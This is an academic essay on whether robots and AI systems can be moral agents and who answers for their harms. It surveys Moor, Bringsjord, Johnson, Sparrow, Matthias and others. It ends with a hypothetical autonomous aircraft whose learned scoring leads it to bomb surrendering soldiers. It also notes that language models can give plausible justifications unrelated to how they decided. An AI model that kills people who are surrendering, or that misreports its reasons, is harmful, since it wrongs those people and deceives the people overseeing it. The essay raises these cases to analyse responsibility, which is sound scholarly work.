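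The roboticist Ronald Arkin objected that Sullins's position "unnecessarily complicates the issue of responsibility assignment for immoral actions". In a later version of the paper, Sullins replied that it will be some time before people meet machines they recognise as moral equals, but that people must grant a machine that status as soon as it deserves it. He added that machines will be partly capable of moral decisions long before then. His reply explains why he wants a category for partial moral agents, but not how an inquiry should divide the blame between a robot and its owner.

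### Other ways to grade machines

Moor (2009), in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, grades machines by the role ethics plays in how they work. An ethical impact agent has good or bad effects, whether or not anyone intended them. Moor's examples are a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time and the robot camel jockeys in Qatar, which reduce the exploitation of child jockeys. An implicit ethical agent, such as a cash machine that must pay out the right amount, has ethical considerations built into its design. An explicit ethical agent can identify ethical information in a variety of situations and find a reasonable course when principles conflict. It uses ethics to decide how to act, whereas the cash machine only behaves in a way that conforms to ethics. A full ethical agent can do the same as an explicit one and also has consciousness, intentionality and free will, as a normal adult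 does.

Moor's four kinds of moral agent are not points on a single scale. A cash machine with better security is a better implicit agent, but it is no closer to weighing honesty against kindness. Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, nevertheless number the kinds as four levels and treat the third, explicit agency, as a spectrum. At the bottom they put a driverless car that, when a crash is unavoidable, counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the smaller number to maximise total happiness. At the top they put a machine that can deal with almost any moral situation, including new ones. The spectrum mainly tracks the range of problems a machine can handle. Asaro (2006), in *What Should We Want From a Robot Ethic?*, similarly describes a continuum from amoral robots to fully autonomous moral agents, along which robots might move gradually as they gain capacities.

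Moor also thinks that ethical competence is usually a matter of degree, since a robot may decide well in some situations and badly in others. He would judge a robot mainly by asking it to justify its decisions and comparing its answers with those of good human decision-makers. A persuasive answer is weaker evidence now than it was in 2009, because language models can write a plausible justification for almost any decision, whether or not it reflects how they made the decision.

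Wallach and Allen use two scales, autonomy and ethical sensitivity. Yale Scientific explains autonomy as what a technology has the power to do, and ethical sensitivity as what inputs it can use in making decisions. A hammer has neither, while a thermostat is sensitive to temperature and can turn on a furnace. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), a survey of the field, defines the second scale more narrowly, as sensitivity to moral considerations. By that definition the thermostat has no ethical sensitivity, because it responds only to temperature, whether or not a baby is sleeping in the room.

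A machine can rank high on one scale without ranking high on the other. An aircraft autopilot has considerable autonomy but little sensitivity to ethical values. MedEthEx, a program that advises on medical ethics, is more sensitive to them but cannot act on its advice. Wallach holds that machines gain moral agency as both autonomy and sensitivity increase, but this does not settle whether the autopilot or MedEthEx has more of it. He also distinguishes operational morality, where the moral significance of a machine's actions lies entirely with the people who design and use it, from functional morality, where the machine can make moral judgements itself without direct instructions. In *A Framework for Grounding the Moral Status of Intelligent Machines*, Scheessele (2018) argues that people can have moral obligations towards a machine only if it has functional morality.

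DeBaets (2014), in *Can a Robot Pursue the Good?*, gives four requirements for a moral agent:

- Embodiment. Its decisions must lead to concrete action in the physical world, though it may act at a distance or in several places at once.
- Learning. It must adapt how it decides, as well as what it does, in the light of experience.
- Empathy. It must recognise that others have thoughts and needs of their own, and be able to tell a toddler from a magazine rack when it rushes to help.
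- An aim at the good. Its good conduct must not be an accident.

She does not require a soul, complete freedom or humanlike consciousness. She argues that existing robots already have rudimentary forms of all four features, and that progress therefore requires refining these features and integrating them better, without any fundamental change.

That is easier to accept for learning than for empathy. Kismet, a sociable robot built at MIT, cowered and whimpered when someone shouted at it. A more sophisticated Kismet might whimper at more appropriate moments without recognising that anyone else had needs. DeBaets admits that people can reasonably question whether a robot's empathy is real, but she gives more weight to what the robot decides and does. She does not consider a machine a moral agent at all if it only follows rules and breaks down when they conflict, however many rules it has.

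### From more autonomy to more moral agency

One might argue that a more autonomous robot is more of a moral agent, because moral agents must be autonomous and autonomy comes in degrees. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) makes a related suggestion, drawn from Wallach and Allen, that how ethically sensitive an artificial system can be depends on how autonomously it can act. The paper describes machines' capacity for moral agency as a sliding scale and leaves the definition of that scale to moral philosophy.

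The reasoning fails if "autonomous" means operationally autonomous. Bacteria live and divide without anyone controlling them, but they are not moral agents to any degree. Parents and teachers supervise a seven-year-old for most of her day, yet they can reasonably ask her to apologise for pushing someone. A prisoner whom guards watch all day is as much a moral agent as a hermit. Being left alone gives people more opportunities to do right or wrong, but it does not improve their ability to tell right from wrong.

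Moral agency seems to require some independence, as Aristotle's control condition implies, and a telerobot lacks it. But once an action is the agent's own, working longer without supervision does not increase its moral agency, and may even be a sign of poor judgement. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews criticises Wallach and Allen for stressing autonomy, because a robot that stops and waits for a human may sometimes be the better solution. The robot nurse probably acted better when it woke its colleague, even though it was acting less independently.

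The reasoning is more convincing if "autonomous" means self-governing, because the ability to examine one's reasons is plausibly part of moral agency. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) distinguishes levels of agency that help explain this ability, although it uses them in discussing which systems are moral patients. An intentional agent pursues goals through beliefs, desires and intentions. A reflective agent can also endorse those states on reflection, and a rational agent can assess them rationally. Sullins reports that Daniel Dennett set a similar requirement, that a culpable machine would need beliefs about its beliefs and desires about its desires. A vacuum cleaner doesn't gain any of these abilities by running for another week, and gaining one would be a change in kind, even if the ability then came in degrees.

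Some recent work defines autonomy to include moral abilities. *Black Box Deployed* (2025) lists "functional autonomy" among its proposed criteria for moral agents built on language models, and defines it as the practical ability to perform complex moral tasks, maintain ethical objectives and adapt to new situations without constant human oversight. A system with more of this kind of autonomy has more moral ability, but only because moral ability is part of the definition.

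Someone who thinks moral agency comes in degrees need not measure it by autonomy alone. *Moral Agency in Silico* (2024) treats moral agency as a gradient and compares several intelligent systems. Two of them have medium autonomy, but one has a medium capacity for moral agency and the other a low one, because responsiveness to reasons also counts. Autonomy itself may not be a single scale. In *The emergence of artificial autonomy*, Cardoso and Pereira divide it into self-control, adaptivity to the environment and response to the environment, so one system could be more autonomous than another in one respect and less in another.

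### Five cases on three measures

The time a person, animal or machine spends without direction is a rough measure of its independence. A guide dog at work rarely goes more than a few minutes without a command. A seven-year-old might play for an hour with no adult in the room, and the robot nurse works a ten-hour night shift with a human on call. A vacuum cleaner might run for a week while its owners are on holiday, and an adult might live alone for years.

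They can also differ in their grasp of moral reasons, which is the ability to notice what makes an action right or wrong and adjust to it. And they can differ in their ability to answer for their conduct by giving their own reasons when asked. The table ranks them on each measure, with 1 as the highest.

| Case | Independence | Grasp of moral reasons | Ability to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 1 | 1 | 1 |
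| Robot nurse | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Seven-year-old | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Vacuum cleaner | 2 | 5 | 4= |
| Guide dog | 5 | 4 | 4= |

Some of these rankings are debatable. The child ranks above the nurse for moral grasp because she knows why hitting is wrong (it hurts) and can work out for herself that pulling a snail out of its shell would be wrong. The nurse ranks above the child for answering, assuming its report is accurate, because it can report which reading and which complaint led it to delay the dose, while the child may only say "I don't know".

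One case clearly ranks above another if it is at least as high on every measure and higher on at least one. By that rule, the adult ranks above all the others, and the child and the nurse both rank above the dog. This settles six of the ten possible comparisons. The rule does not rank the vacuum cleaner against the dog, the child or the nurse, because the vacuum cleaner is more independent than they are but has a poorer grasp of moral reasons. It also does not rank the child against the nurse.

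Adding up the ranks would put them all in a single order. If the tied cases each count as 4.5 and the lowest total is best, the adult scores 3, the nurse 8, the child 9, the vacuum cleaner 11.5 and the dog 13.5. The vacuum cleaner would then be more of a moral agent than the guide dog, which is hard to believe. If moral grasp is counted three times, the adult scores 5, the child 13, the nurse 14, and the vacuum cleaner and the dog 21.5 each, so the child now ranks above the nurse. Choosing between these weightings requires already knowing how much each measure matters to moral agency.

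Without independence as a measure, the vacuum cleaner ranks last, and only the child and the nurse can't be ranked against each other. Someone who thinks the nurse has the better moral grasp, perhaps because it knows more about consent and medicines, could settle that comparison too. But as long as independence counts as a separate measure, the vacuum cleaner makes a single ranking impossible.

### A scale or a threshold

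A property can come in degrees and still have a threshold. Drivers vary in skill, for example, but either pass or fail their test. *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency* takes a similar view of moral machines. It allows that they could exist but insists that they would have to be full moral agents, so a machine that merely models moral behaviour would not qualify. On this view, Moor's explicit agents might be very useful without being moral agents.

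A threshold for moral agency fits the way people treat one another. Adults differ greatly in moral insight, but nobody thinks the more perceptive of two thieves is more of a moral agent. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes human ethics as fundamentally egalitarian, emphasizing the equality of all moral agents. Sullins, whose scale has no upper limit, accepts that future robots might have more autonomy, clearer intentions and a finer sense of responsibility than most humans, and that their moral status might then exceed that of humans.

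A strict threshold, however, can make a small difference matter too much. *Artificial Persons* (2026) describes hypothetical AI systems that fall just short of the ordinary human range of sentience but have what it calls the two moral powers (in John Rawls's philosophy, a sense of justice and a conception of the good). If moral personhood requires sentience within that range, these systems are no more moral persons than a rock is. Similarly, it would be strange if a child went from no moral agency to full moral agency in a single day.

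Setting a minimum, with degrees above it, avoids both this sudden jump and ranking the vacuum cleaner highly. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) proposes such a structure for agency in general. An agent needs at least standing intent, perception of its situation, a way of appraising what is significant, constrained selection, and feedback with revision. The paper calls this minimum "a floor, not a score", and systems above it can be agents to different degrees. For moral agency, the minimum might be some grasp of moral reasons. Bacteria and vacuum cleaners would then fall below it however long they operated unattended, while a seven-year-old would be above it but still have much to learn.

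The minimum may depend on what people want to use the judgement for. Parents can expect a seven-year-old to say sorry, but a court in England cannot convict a child under ten of a crime. Something similar may hold for machines. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* describes possible military robots that would respond to moral considerations, criticism and blame within their own field but could not feel pain. If the robot nurse responded to criticism in this way and gave a resident the wrong dose, the managers could sensibly ask for its reasons and stop it giving out medicines if the reasons were poor. It is less clear that the resident's daughter would have any reason to be angry with the robot rather than with the home.

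## PERI, a robot programmed to do right or wrong

If designers had scripted everything the robot nurse did on its night shift, most people would credit them for its considerate behaviour. The philosopher and computer scientist Selmer Bringsjord takes a similar view of every robot, however clever. He illustrated this with PERI, a robot arm that his laboratory had originally built to match human intelligence at various tasks.

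As Sullins describes the demonstration, PERI either holds on to a globe, which represents doing something good, or drops it, which represents doing something bad. A program written by people determines which it does. The programmers could make PERI's action unpredictable, even to themselves, by adding a random factor. For example, the program might generate a number between 0 and 1 and drop the globe if the number is below 0.5. But the outcome would then be a matter of chance, so PERI still would not have chosen it freely. Bringsjord concludes that robots will never have an autonomous will and so will never be moral agents.

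PERI is an easy case, because dropping the globe is bad only in that the laboratory chose it to represent something bad. A PERI instructed to let go would do so even if a cat were asleep under the arm. It therefore fails Fischer and Ravizza's test of responsiveness to reasons, whoever wrote its program. But Bringsjord's argument is also meant to cover a robot that would notice the cat and hold on. Susan Wolf reached a similar verdict about an imaginary android that makes decisions and judgements. In a passage that *Wolf's Argument and the Problem of Original Agency* quotes, she holds that people should take only the objective attitude to it, because its choices result only from its programming.

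### Lovelace's objection and Turing's answer

In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the machine could not originate anything and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Alan Turing called this "Lady Lovelace's Objection" and answered it in his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*.

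Turing answered two versions of the objection. The first was that a machine can never do anything new. He replied that nobody can be certain that her own original work did not grow from what others taught her. The second was that a machine can never surprise anyone. He replied that machines often surprised him, usually because he had calculated carelessly. He thought this version relied on the assumption that someone who knows a fact also knows everything that follows from it, a mistake philosophers are prone to make. A programmer, for example, may know every line of a program without knowing what it will do.

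This answers Lovelace better than it answers Bringsjord. A bridge that collapses surprises its engineers, but it did not choose to collapse. Bringsjord asks where a choice comes from, and it can come entirely from the programmers even if they did not foresee it.

Turing's proposal for a machine that learns is more relevant. He suggested building something like a child's mind and educating it, and he expected that its teacher would often know very little about what was going on inside. He also recommended giving it a random element. Suppose a machine has to find a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. It could try 51, 52 and so on, or try numbers at random until one works. Either way, it would stop at 81, because 8 + 1 = 9 and 9 × 9 = 81. Similarly, a robot could come up with possible actions at random and reject any that would hurt someone. Its conduct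 would then be partly random without being arbitrary. Bringsjord's choice between a fixed program and a random one leaves out this possibility. He could reply that the programmers wrote the test for rejecting actions, so the choice is still theirs.

### Whether people are programmed too

Sullins replies that socialisation is also a kind of programming. People's beliefs, goals and desires come from their culture, education, environment and brain chemistry, so if Bringsjord's argument works, people are "no better off than PERI" and are not moral agents either. Sullins concludes that the strong free will Bringsjord demands is a red herring, because people may lack it as well as robots.

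This reply shows at most that Bringsjord's argument proves too much, because it would also rule out people. It does not show that any robot is a moral agent. Similarly, pointing out that seals are mammals refutes the argument that whales cannot be mammals because they live in water, but it does not show that whales are mammals. The case for a robot's moral agency has to come from what the robot can do. PERI can do very little, so Bringsjord is probably right about PERI, even if his reason is a poor one.

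Bringsjord can also deny that people are like PERI. He has argued for many years that human minds are more than computer programs, and he might say that upbringing influences a person's choices without fixing them. But the dilemma he poses for robots is also an old problem about people, and he then has to explain how a human choice can be neither fixed by earlier causes nor a matter of chance. If a woman's character and circumstances leave open whether she returns a lost wallet, and she returns it, something must make this her choice and not luck. Philosophers who believe in this kind of freedom have proposed explanations, such as that the person herself causes the choice, but none is generally accepted.

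### Johnson's case against computers as moral agents

Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, also denies that computers can be moral agents, but she thinks it is a mistake to treat them as morally neutral. She takes five conditions for moral action from the standard philosophical account:

1. The agent has an internal state made up of mental states such as beliefs and desires. One of them must be an "intending to act".
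2. The agent does something outwardly, with its body.
3. The internal state causes this outward behaviour.
4. The behaviour has an effect in the world.
5. The effect is on a moral patient, whom it can help or harm.

She accepts that a computer can plausibly meet all of these conditions except the one about mental states. For example, changes inside a computer may cause it to send a signal that turns off a patient's life support. But she thinks computers have no mental states, and that even if they had beliefs and desires of some kind, they would have no intendings to act.

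Johnson illustrates this with two men, John and Jack. Both believe that Mary is about to do something reprehensible, want to stop her, and see a gun within reach. John picks it up and shoots her, while Jack does nothing. According to Johnson, John formed an intending to act and Jack did not, and the difference comes from their freedom. She admits that this freedom is "somewhat mysterious", but thinks that morality makes no sense without it. The mystery is a serious weakness in an argument about machines, because if nothing in John's beliefs and desires explains why he fired and Jack did not, a critic can ask why John's intending was not just chance, as Bringsjord asks about PERI with a random factor.

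She also considers computers whose behaviour is not deterministic, such as some that learn. She responds that people cannot know whether such a computer is free in the way humans are. Yet she concludes that computers "are not and can never be" independent moral agents. If nobody can know whether a computer has the relevant freedom, the reasonable conclusion is that it might.

This makes her argument look circular. She seems to assume that only humans have the freedom that morality requires and then to find that computers lack it. She answers in part that the five conditions come from a long tradition of thinking about human action, and that she did not invent them to exclude computers. Anyone who disagrees, she says, can criticise that tradition or show that computers meet its conditions. She adds that calling a computer's internal states "mental" in some extended sense only blurs what moral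 agency is. This is a fair defence of her definition, but it gives no evidence that computers fail to meet it.

Her best answer is that artefacts are always products of human decisions and behave as they do because people designed them and put them to use, which does not depend on hidden freedom. Suppose a child is killed by stepping on a landmine years after a battle. Nobody was controlling the mine or meant to kill that child, but the designer's and the soldiers' intentions explain why the mine was there and why it exploded. She thinks the same is true of a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, plants a worm in them, and learns better methods of breaking in, because even its learning follows the design. She says that the designer, the program and the user act together, so the program is part of an action but "not alone an actor". She calls computers moral entities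 because they help to make up human actions and because it matters morally how people have designed them to behave.

As the landmine shows, a machine can operate unattended while its behaviour still depends on human decisions. But people can act together and each be a moral agent, as two burglars are when one picks the lock and the other takes the silver. Human involvement in a robot's actions therefore does not rule out the robot's own agency. Children are also products of human decisions, and they grow up within human institutions. Johnson could reply that parents do not design a child to respond to particular inputs with particular outputs. In that case, how someone made the agent matters, not just the fact that someone made it.

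### Agents that someone else designed

Philosophers of free will have discussed imaginary people whose makers or manipulators shaped their characters. Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, uses these discussions to ask whether people could design a moral agent. In each of Derk Pereboom's four cases, a man called Plum kills a woman called White for selfish reasons. Plum can generally respond to moral reasons, and no irresistible desire drives him to kill. The cases differ only in where his selfishness comes from, and each has a rough counterpart among robots.

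| Source of Plum's selfish reasoning | Counterpart for a robot |
|---|---|
| Neuroscientists control his brain by a kind of radio as he deliberates | A hidden operator steers the robot |
| Neuroscientists programmed him at the beginning of his life | Programmers wrote its code before switching it on |
| His family and community trained him when he was too young to resist | Trainers corrected its behaviour until it behaved as they wished |
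| Ordinary causes shaped him in a world where the past fixes the future | Its behaviour developed without anyone planning it |

Pereboom expects readers to agree that Plum is not responsible for committing a murder when neuroscientists control him directly. He then argues that it makes no difference whether they programmed Plum seconds before the murder or decades earlier, at the beginning of his life. He thinks it also makes no difference if a strict community or ordinary causes shaped Plum instead of neuroscientists. He concludes that nobody is responsible if earlier causes determine everything people do.

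This argument does little to support the view that people are responsible but robots cannot be. If it succeeds, it rules out responsibility for people as well as robots, at least if earlier causes fix what people do. If it fails, some difference in the table must be relevant, and a robot might be on the same side of it as people.

In Alfred Mele's zygote example, Diana, a being who knows everything about the laws of nature and the state of the universe, assembles a fertilised egg in a woman called Mary. She arranges its atoms so that it will grow into a man, Ernie, who thirty years later will deliberate rationally and decide to act in a way that brings about an event she wants. Ernie has excellent self-control, and nobody interferes with him after his conception. He still does exactly what Diana planned, and many people feel that he is not responsible for it.

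If Ernie is not responsible, then neither is a robot whose engineer foresaw and intended everything it would do. PERI with a fixed program comes close to being such a robot, since it has only two possible actions and its programmers know which it will perform. But no engineer could foresee everything a more complex robot would do over thirty years. Gudmunsen points out that Pereboom's neuroscientists, who are fallible, resemble human designers more closely than Diana does.

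### Values that engineers put in

Philosophers who deny that robots can be responsible usually name a capacity that robots lack, such as the ability to suffer. Roboticists reply that they can build that capacity into the next generation. Hakli and Mäkelä, in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, avoid this exchange by granting robots every capacity anyone might require, including consciousness, emotions and critical reflection on their own values. They argue that even such a robot would not be responsible, because of how it acquired these capacities.

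They rely on another of Mele's examples. Ann is a philosopher who loves her work and does it twelve hours a day. Beth is just as talented but has decided, after years of reflection, that other things matter more. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann, so he hires brainwashers who secretly replace Beth's values with Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann, enjoys it as much, and approves of her new life whenever she reflects on it. Mele thinks that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not. Since their minds are now alike in every relevant way, the difference must be in their histories.

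The brainwashers removed values that Beth already had, but a new robot has no values to remove. Hakli and Mäkelä therefore turn to Mele's account of compulsion. On this account, a value is not authentically a person's own if she is psychologically unable to give it up and did not arrange this herself. Mele imagines a devil who creates an agent with such values already in place. The devil overrides no earlier values, but the agent's values are still compelled. Hakli and Mäkelä say the same is true of robots, whose engineers choose their basic values for them.

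Hakli and Mäkelä answer the claim that people are programmed too. They accept that outside causes may fully determine human character, but argue that the kind of cause matters. They imagine a soldier's son who takes on his domineering father's values and becomes a mercenary. After years of bloodshed he begins to question what he is doing and ends up a peace activist. He was able to give up the values he grew up with, but Hakli and Mäkelä doubt that a robot could give up the ones its engineers chose. In a later article, *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), they add that if robots cannot be moral agents, they cannot be partly responsible either. They are answering philosophers who think that a robot can bear part of the responsibility for what people do under its influence, even if it is not a full moral agent.

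The argument may still exclude too many people. Hakli and Mäkelä note that, for Mele, compulsion does not have to come from another agent. Evolution gave people an aversion to pain and a need for company, and most people could not give these up if they tried, so these attitudes seem to be compelled too. The mercenary gave up a great deal, but probably because he already cared about suffering, and he may not have been able to stop caring. Hardly anyone is responsible if responsibility requires that none of an agent's basic motives are compelled. But if an agent only has to be able to revise many of its values in light of its other values, a robot might qualify.

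### Whether history matters

Beth is responsible, however, on theories that consider only an agent's present make-up. Harry Frankfurt holds that people are responsible for actions if they identify with the motives behind them, however they came to have those motives. In a passage that Gudmunsen quotes, he writes that "it is what we are, rather than the history of our development, that counts". Gary Watson likewise sees no reason why control by a designer should threaten freedom any more than control by nature does. On these theories, a robot that reflected on its values and endorsed them could be responsible even if engineers had chosen every one. But many philosophers find it hard to accept that Beth is responsible for the life the brainwashers gave her.

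A theory can take history into account without ruling out designed agents. Fischer thinks Plum is not responsible when neuroscientists manipulate him as an adult, because his reasoning is then not his own. But he thinks Plum can be responsible if they programmed him at the start, since he never had any other way of reasoning for them to override. On this view, a robot's responsibility would depend partly on when it was engineered. A care robot fresh from the factory would be like Ernie. If it had worked for years and revised its priorities with experience, and its owner then secretly replaced them to save money, it would be more like Beth.

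Gudmunsen uses "the Design Hypothesis" for the claim that designed agents cannot be responsible. He defines designing as intentionally creating or modifying something physical so that it has a function. For the hypothesis to apply, that function must also explain much of what the thing does. An engineer who alters one gene in an embryo to protect the future child from cancer has not designed the child in this sense, because the alteration explains hardly any of her behaviour. Dogs are a borderline case, since selective breeding explains a good deal of their behaviour. Evolution does not design anything, because it has no intentions.

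He shares the intuition that Ernie and the Plum whom neuroscientists programmed at birth are not responsible, and he thinks that designers usually do undermine the autonomy of what they make. But he rejects the Design Hypothesis because he thinks some kinds of design might produce autonomous agents. He thinks the most promising method is to let artificial organisms evolve until they respond to moral reasons. Presumably the designers would set up the conditions and let the values develop on their own. Gudmunsen (2025), in *Designing responsible agents*, goes further, arguing that responsible designed agents are possible on every mainstream theory of responsibility. The theories differ in how much they restrict the designers, so building such an agent would be much harder on some than on others.

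Engineers can often examine a robot's history more easily than a person's, because they may have kept its code and training records. But they cannot check in the same way whether it really endorses its values. If history matters to responsibility, they could sometimes conclude that a robot is not responsible without settling whether it has a mind.

### When a machine learns its values

A large language model learns to produce text from an enormous quantity of human writing, without anyone writing it an instruction like PERI's. Its developers adjust billions of numbers, first so that it predicts text well and then so that it behaves more as they want. Lovelace's objection in its original form does not fit such a system, because the developers could not have written out the instructions for what it does. Unlike Diana, they have to test the model to find out whether the training worked.

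Johnson thinks this changes nothing essential. Designers who do not know what their program will do are taking a risk, but the program is still theirs. Hakli and Mäkelä also think learning makes no difference, because a machine needs some objective before it can learn anything. Their example is a reward function, a rule that scores a machine's behaviour during training so that the machine learns to do whatever scores well. In their view, this objective is a value that the programmers have compelled the machine to have.

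However, a reward function can be used to train a machine without becoming one of the machine's values. Developers can remove it after training, and the machine will still behave as it learned to. Evolution similarly favoured people who had many surviving children, but plenty of people want none. This weakens the claim that the programmers' objective is a value the machine can't give up, though it doesn't make whatever values the machine acquired any more its own.

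Some developers state which values they are trying to instil. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new version of the constitution for its Claude models, which describes the character and values it wants them to have. The company mostly explains its reasons instead of listing rules, because it wants the models to use judgement and, ideally, to agree with the values. It observes that everyone's character comes from somewhere, and hopes a model can be free in the sense of acting on values it endorses, which is close to Frankfurt's view. But the company also concedes that training on the document influences whether a model endorses it. Like Beth's approval of her new life, the model's endorsement is therefore weak evidence that the values are right.

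The constitution also includes a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping anyone make weapons capable of mass casualties, which a model should keep to however persuasive the arguments against them seem. If the training succeeds, the model will be unable to give up these commitments, so on Mele's account they are compelled. That alone does not make the model very different from people. A decent person may be unable to bring herself to torture a child, whatever anyone says to her, entirely because of her upbringing, and we would not think her less of a moral agent for it.

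A greater difference is that if the mercenary decides killing for money is wrong, he can act on that belief for the rest of his life. A language model's training is normally over before it talks to the public. The model may accept a good argument against one of its values during a conversation, but the conversation does not change the numbers that training produced, so the next user will usually get the same model as before. Anthropic says that it asks its models for comments on the constitution, so their objections might affect how it trains later models, but the company decides which objections to act on.

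## The robot weapon and the responsibility of its makers

If a robot cannot be responsible for what it does because people designed it, the responsibility may still not fall on the designers. Sparrow (2007) argued in *Killer Robots* that it may fall on nobody. He imagined an armed aircraft controlled by a sophisticated artificial intelligence. It bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have put down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The machine has not malfunctioned, and it understands the situation. It also has reasons for the bombing. For example, it may have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, or it may want revenge for robots that the enemy has destroyed. None of its reasons justifies the killings, and a human pilot who did the same would face a war crimes charge.

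Sparrow adds in a note that these reasons are an observer's interpretation, and that the machine may only be running a calculation that weighs battlefield factors. He asks who should stand trial, rejects the programmers, the officer who sent the weapon and the machine itself, and concludes that it would be unethical for armies to use such weapons.

### Three possible defendants

In 2007 armies already had weapons that could find their own way to a target. Sparrow thought these weapons, which have operational autonomy, raised no more ethical questions than other long-range weapons. The weapon in his example is closer to self-governing, since it acts on its own beliefs and values and can revise at least its beliefs.

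The programmers would be to blame if they had been negligent, but Sparrow thinks they might not have been. They may have warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case whoever sends it into battle accepts the risk. The more autonomous a machine is, the more it can also make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares the programmers to parents, who are not responsible for what their children do after leaving home.

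If the weapon really chooses its own targets, the officer's orders influence what it does without determining it, and Sparrow thinks that at some point it becomes unfair to blame the officer for its choices. This would distinguish the officer from one who orders an artillery barrage and answers for the deaths when shells land in the wrong place, since a shell does not choose where to land.

People could withhold any wages the machine earned, lock it up or destroy it. Sparrow thinks these would be punishments only if the machine suffered, and suffered in such a way that people would have to feel they had seriously wronged it if it later turned out to be innocent. He doubts that any machine will ever meet this standard. One that did would be a moral person, so an army that used it to spare its soldiers' lives would be risking the lives of a new kind of soldier instead.

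Sparrow compares robot weapons to child soldiers. A child with a rifle makes real decisions, so his commander does not control him, but he does not understand enough to deserve punishment. Sparrow expects robot weapons to be in the same position for the foreseeable future. But the comparison may weaken Sparrow's argument. Most people would blame the commander who armed the child for the deaths that followed, and more harshly because the child did not know better.

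It matters to Sparrow that somebody can answer for the deaths because he thinks an army owes this to its enemies. If nobody takes responsibility for killing them, the army treats them like vermin. Their relatives are also entitled to know who was responsible and why they died. His conclusion depends on six claims, and rejecting any one of them is enough to resist it:

1. It is wrong to use a weapon in war if, typically, nobody can justly answer for the deaths it causes.
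2. Programmers are not responsible for choices that they could neither predict nor control.
3. Officers are not responsible for deaths if the weapon itself chose the target.
4. A machine can be responsible only if people could punish it, which requires that it can suffer.
5. Robot weapons will not be able to suffer in this way for the foreseeable future.
6. There is nobody else who could be responsible.

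The claim that responsibility requires suffering is easy to doubt. On Schlick's theory, for example, a machine would be responsible if punishment or correction changed how it behaved. But most replies to Sparrow concern the humans involved, and they also apply to an earlier argument about much simpler machines.

### Lifts, rovers and robot dogs

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) gave the problem its usual name. Matthias starts with ordinary machines, where the operator learns from the manufacturer's manual how a machine will behave. This gives her control over it, and therefore responsibility for it. If someone burns her house down while using a candle normally, she is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Sometimes nobody is at fault, as when a technician on Earth steers a rover into a hole on Mars during a sandstorm, when radio signals take 20 minutes to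 arrive. Society treats the loss as an accident and bears the cost.

Matthias then imagines a rover that steers itself and remembers which kinds of terrain were easy to cross. It too falls into a hole. The operator gave no command that led it there, and the programmer can say that the program was sound and the rover based its decision on experience it gathered on Mars. In another example, a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and he misses an important meeting. In a third, a robot dog learns that galloping saves its battery and runs into a small child.

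He explains the loss of control by comparing ways of programming. A programmer who writes every line of a conventional program can inspect it and correct any mistake. A neural network stores what it has learned as numbers that nobody can read directly, so its makers can only test how it behaves. A machine that uses reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error, may keep learning while it is in use, so the tests go out of date. It also has to make mistakes to learn. In genetic programming, a simulated process of evolution writes the program, and the designer has even less control.

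Matthias argues that it is unjust to blame people for what a machine does unless they had enough control over it. The makers of learning machines, he says, cannot predict or control what their machines will do in a particular situation. Often nobody can supervise the machines either, because they work too fast or have more information than the supervisor. And society will not give them up, because simpler machines cannot do the same jobs. He concludes that there will be more and more harms for which nobody can justly be held responsible.

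Matthias's argument differs from Sparrow's. Matthias's lift has no values and makes no choices in Sparrow's sense, and Sparrow himself says that being unpredictable does not make a machine autonomous. If Matthias is right, the responsibility gap already exists for machines like the lift, whereas on Sparrow's argument alone it will open only when machines start to make decisions that are really their own.

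### Taking a foreseeable risk

Unpredictability does not usually excuse people. A contractor who leaves scaffolding loose in a gale cannot predict which pole will fall or whom it will hit, but he is still to blame if someone is hit. Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, makes the point with a machine that runs on a randomising program. If you use it knowing that it is dangerous and that you cannot control it, you can be responsible for the harm it does.

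To avoid negligence, people must foresee a kind of harm and take reasonable care to prevent it, but they do not need to foresee the particular event. Matthias argues that statistical knowledge, for example that 97 per cent of lifts run within 1 per cent of their best performance, is no help because it does not guarantee that a given lift will work properly. But such knowledge is enough for a manufacturer to take reasonable care. If three lifts in a hundred perform badly, the manufacturer can fit a button that overrides the learned behaviour. Matthias admits in a note that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. He calls this a different point, but it may be the only one that matters to the stranded executive.

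*Artificial moral agents are infeasible with foreseeable technologies* (2015) gives a similar answer. It accepts that some machines are unpredictable and places some of the responsibility on the people who choose to build or use them. Matthias had suggested that society as a whole decides to use a risky technology. The paper replies that individual people make these decisions, even if many of them are following others.

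If a harm occurs even though everyone took reasonable care, it is hard to see how it differs from the loss of the first rover, which Matthias himself regards as an ordinary accident. Peter Königs pressed this difficulty in a 2022 article, arguing that those who believe in responsibility gaps need to say more clearly when they arise. The law can also separate compensation from blame, for example by making the keeper of a dangerous animal pay for injuries even if she was careful. *Learning robots and human responsibility* (Marino and Tamburrini 2006) accordingly discusses both liability for damage and moral responsibility in light of the limits on predicting what learning robots will do.

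### One strike in stages

Suppose an army's robot aircraft attacks a group of soldiers whenever the attack scores above zero. The score is the military value of the target, plus the burden of guarding the soldiers if they become prisoners, minus 50 points if they are surrendering. The aircraft learns the burden of guarding from experience, so nobody knows in advance what figure it will use.

One group with a military value of 20 surrenders close to friendly troops, where the burden of guarding them is 10. The score is 20 + 10 − 50 = −20, and the aircraft leaves them alone. Another group with the same value surrenders in a remote valley, where the aircraft puts the burden at 40. The score is 20 + 40 − 50 = 10, and it bombs them. As in Sparrow's example, the aircraft registers the surrender and attacks because guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, not because of a targeting error.

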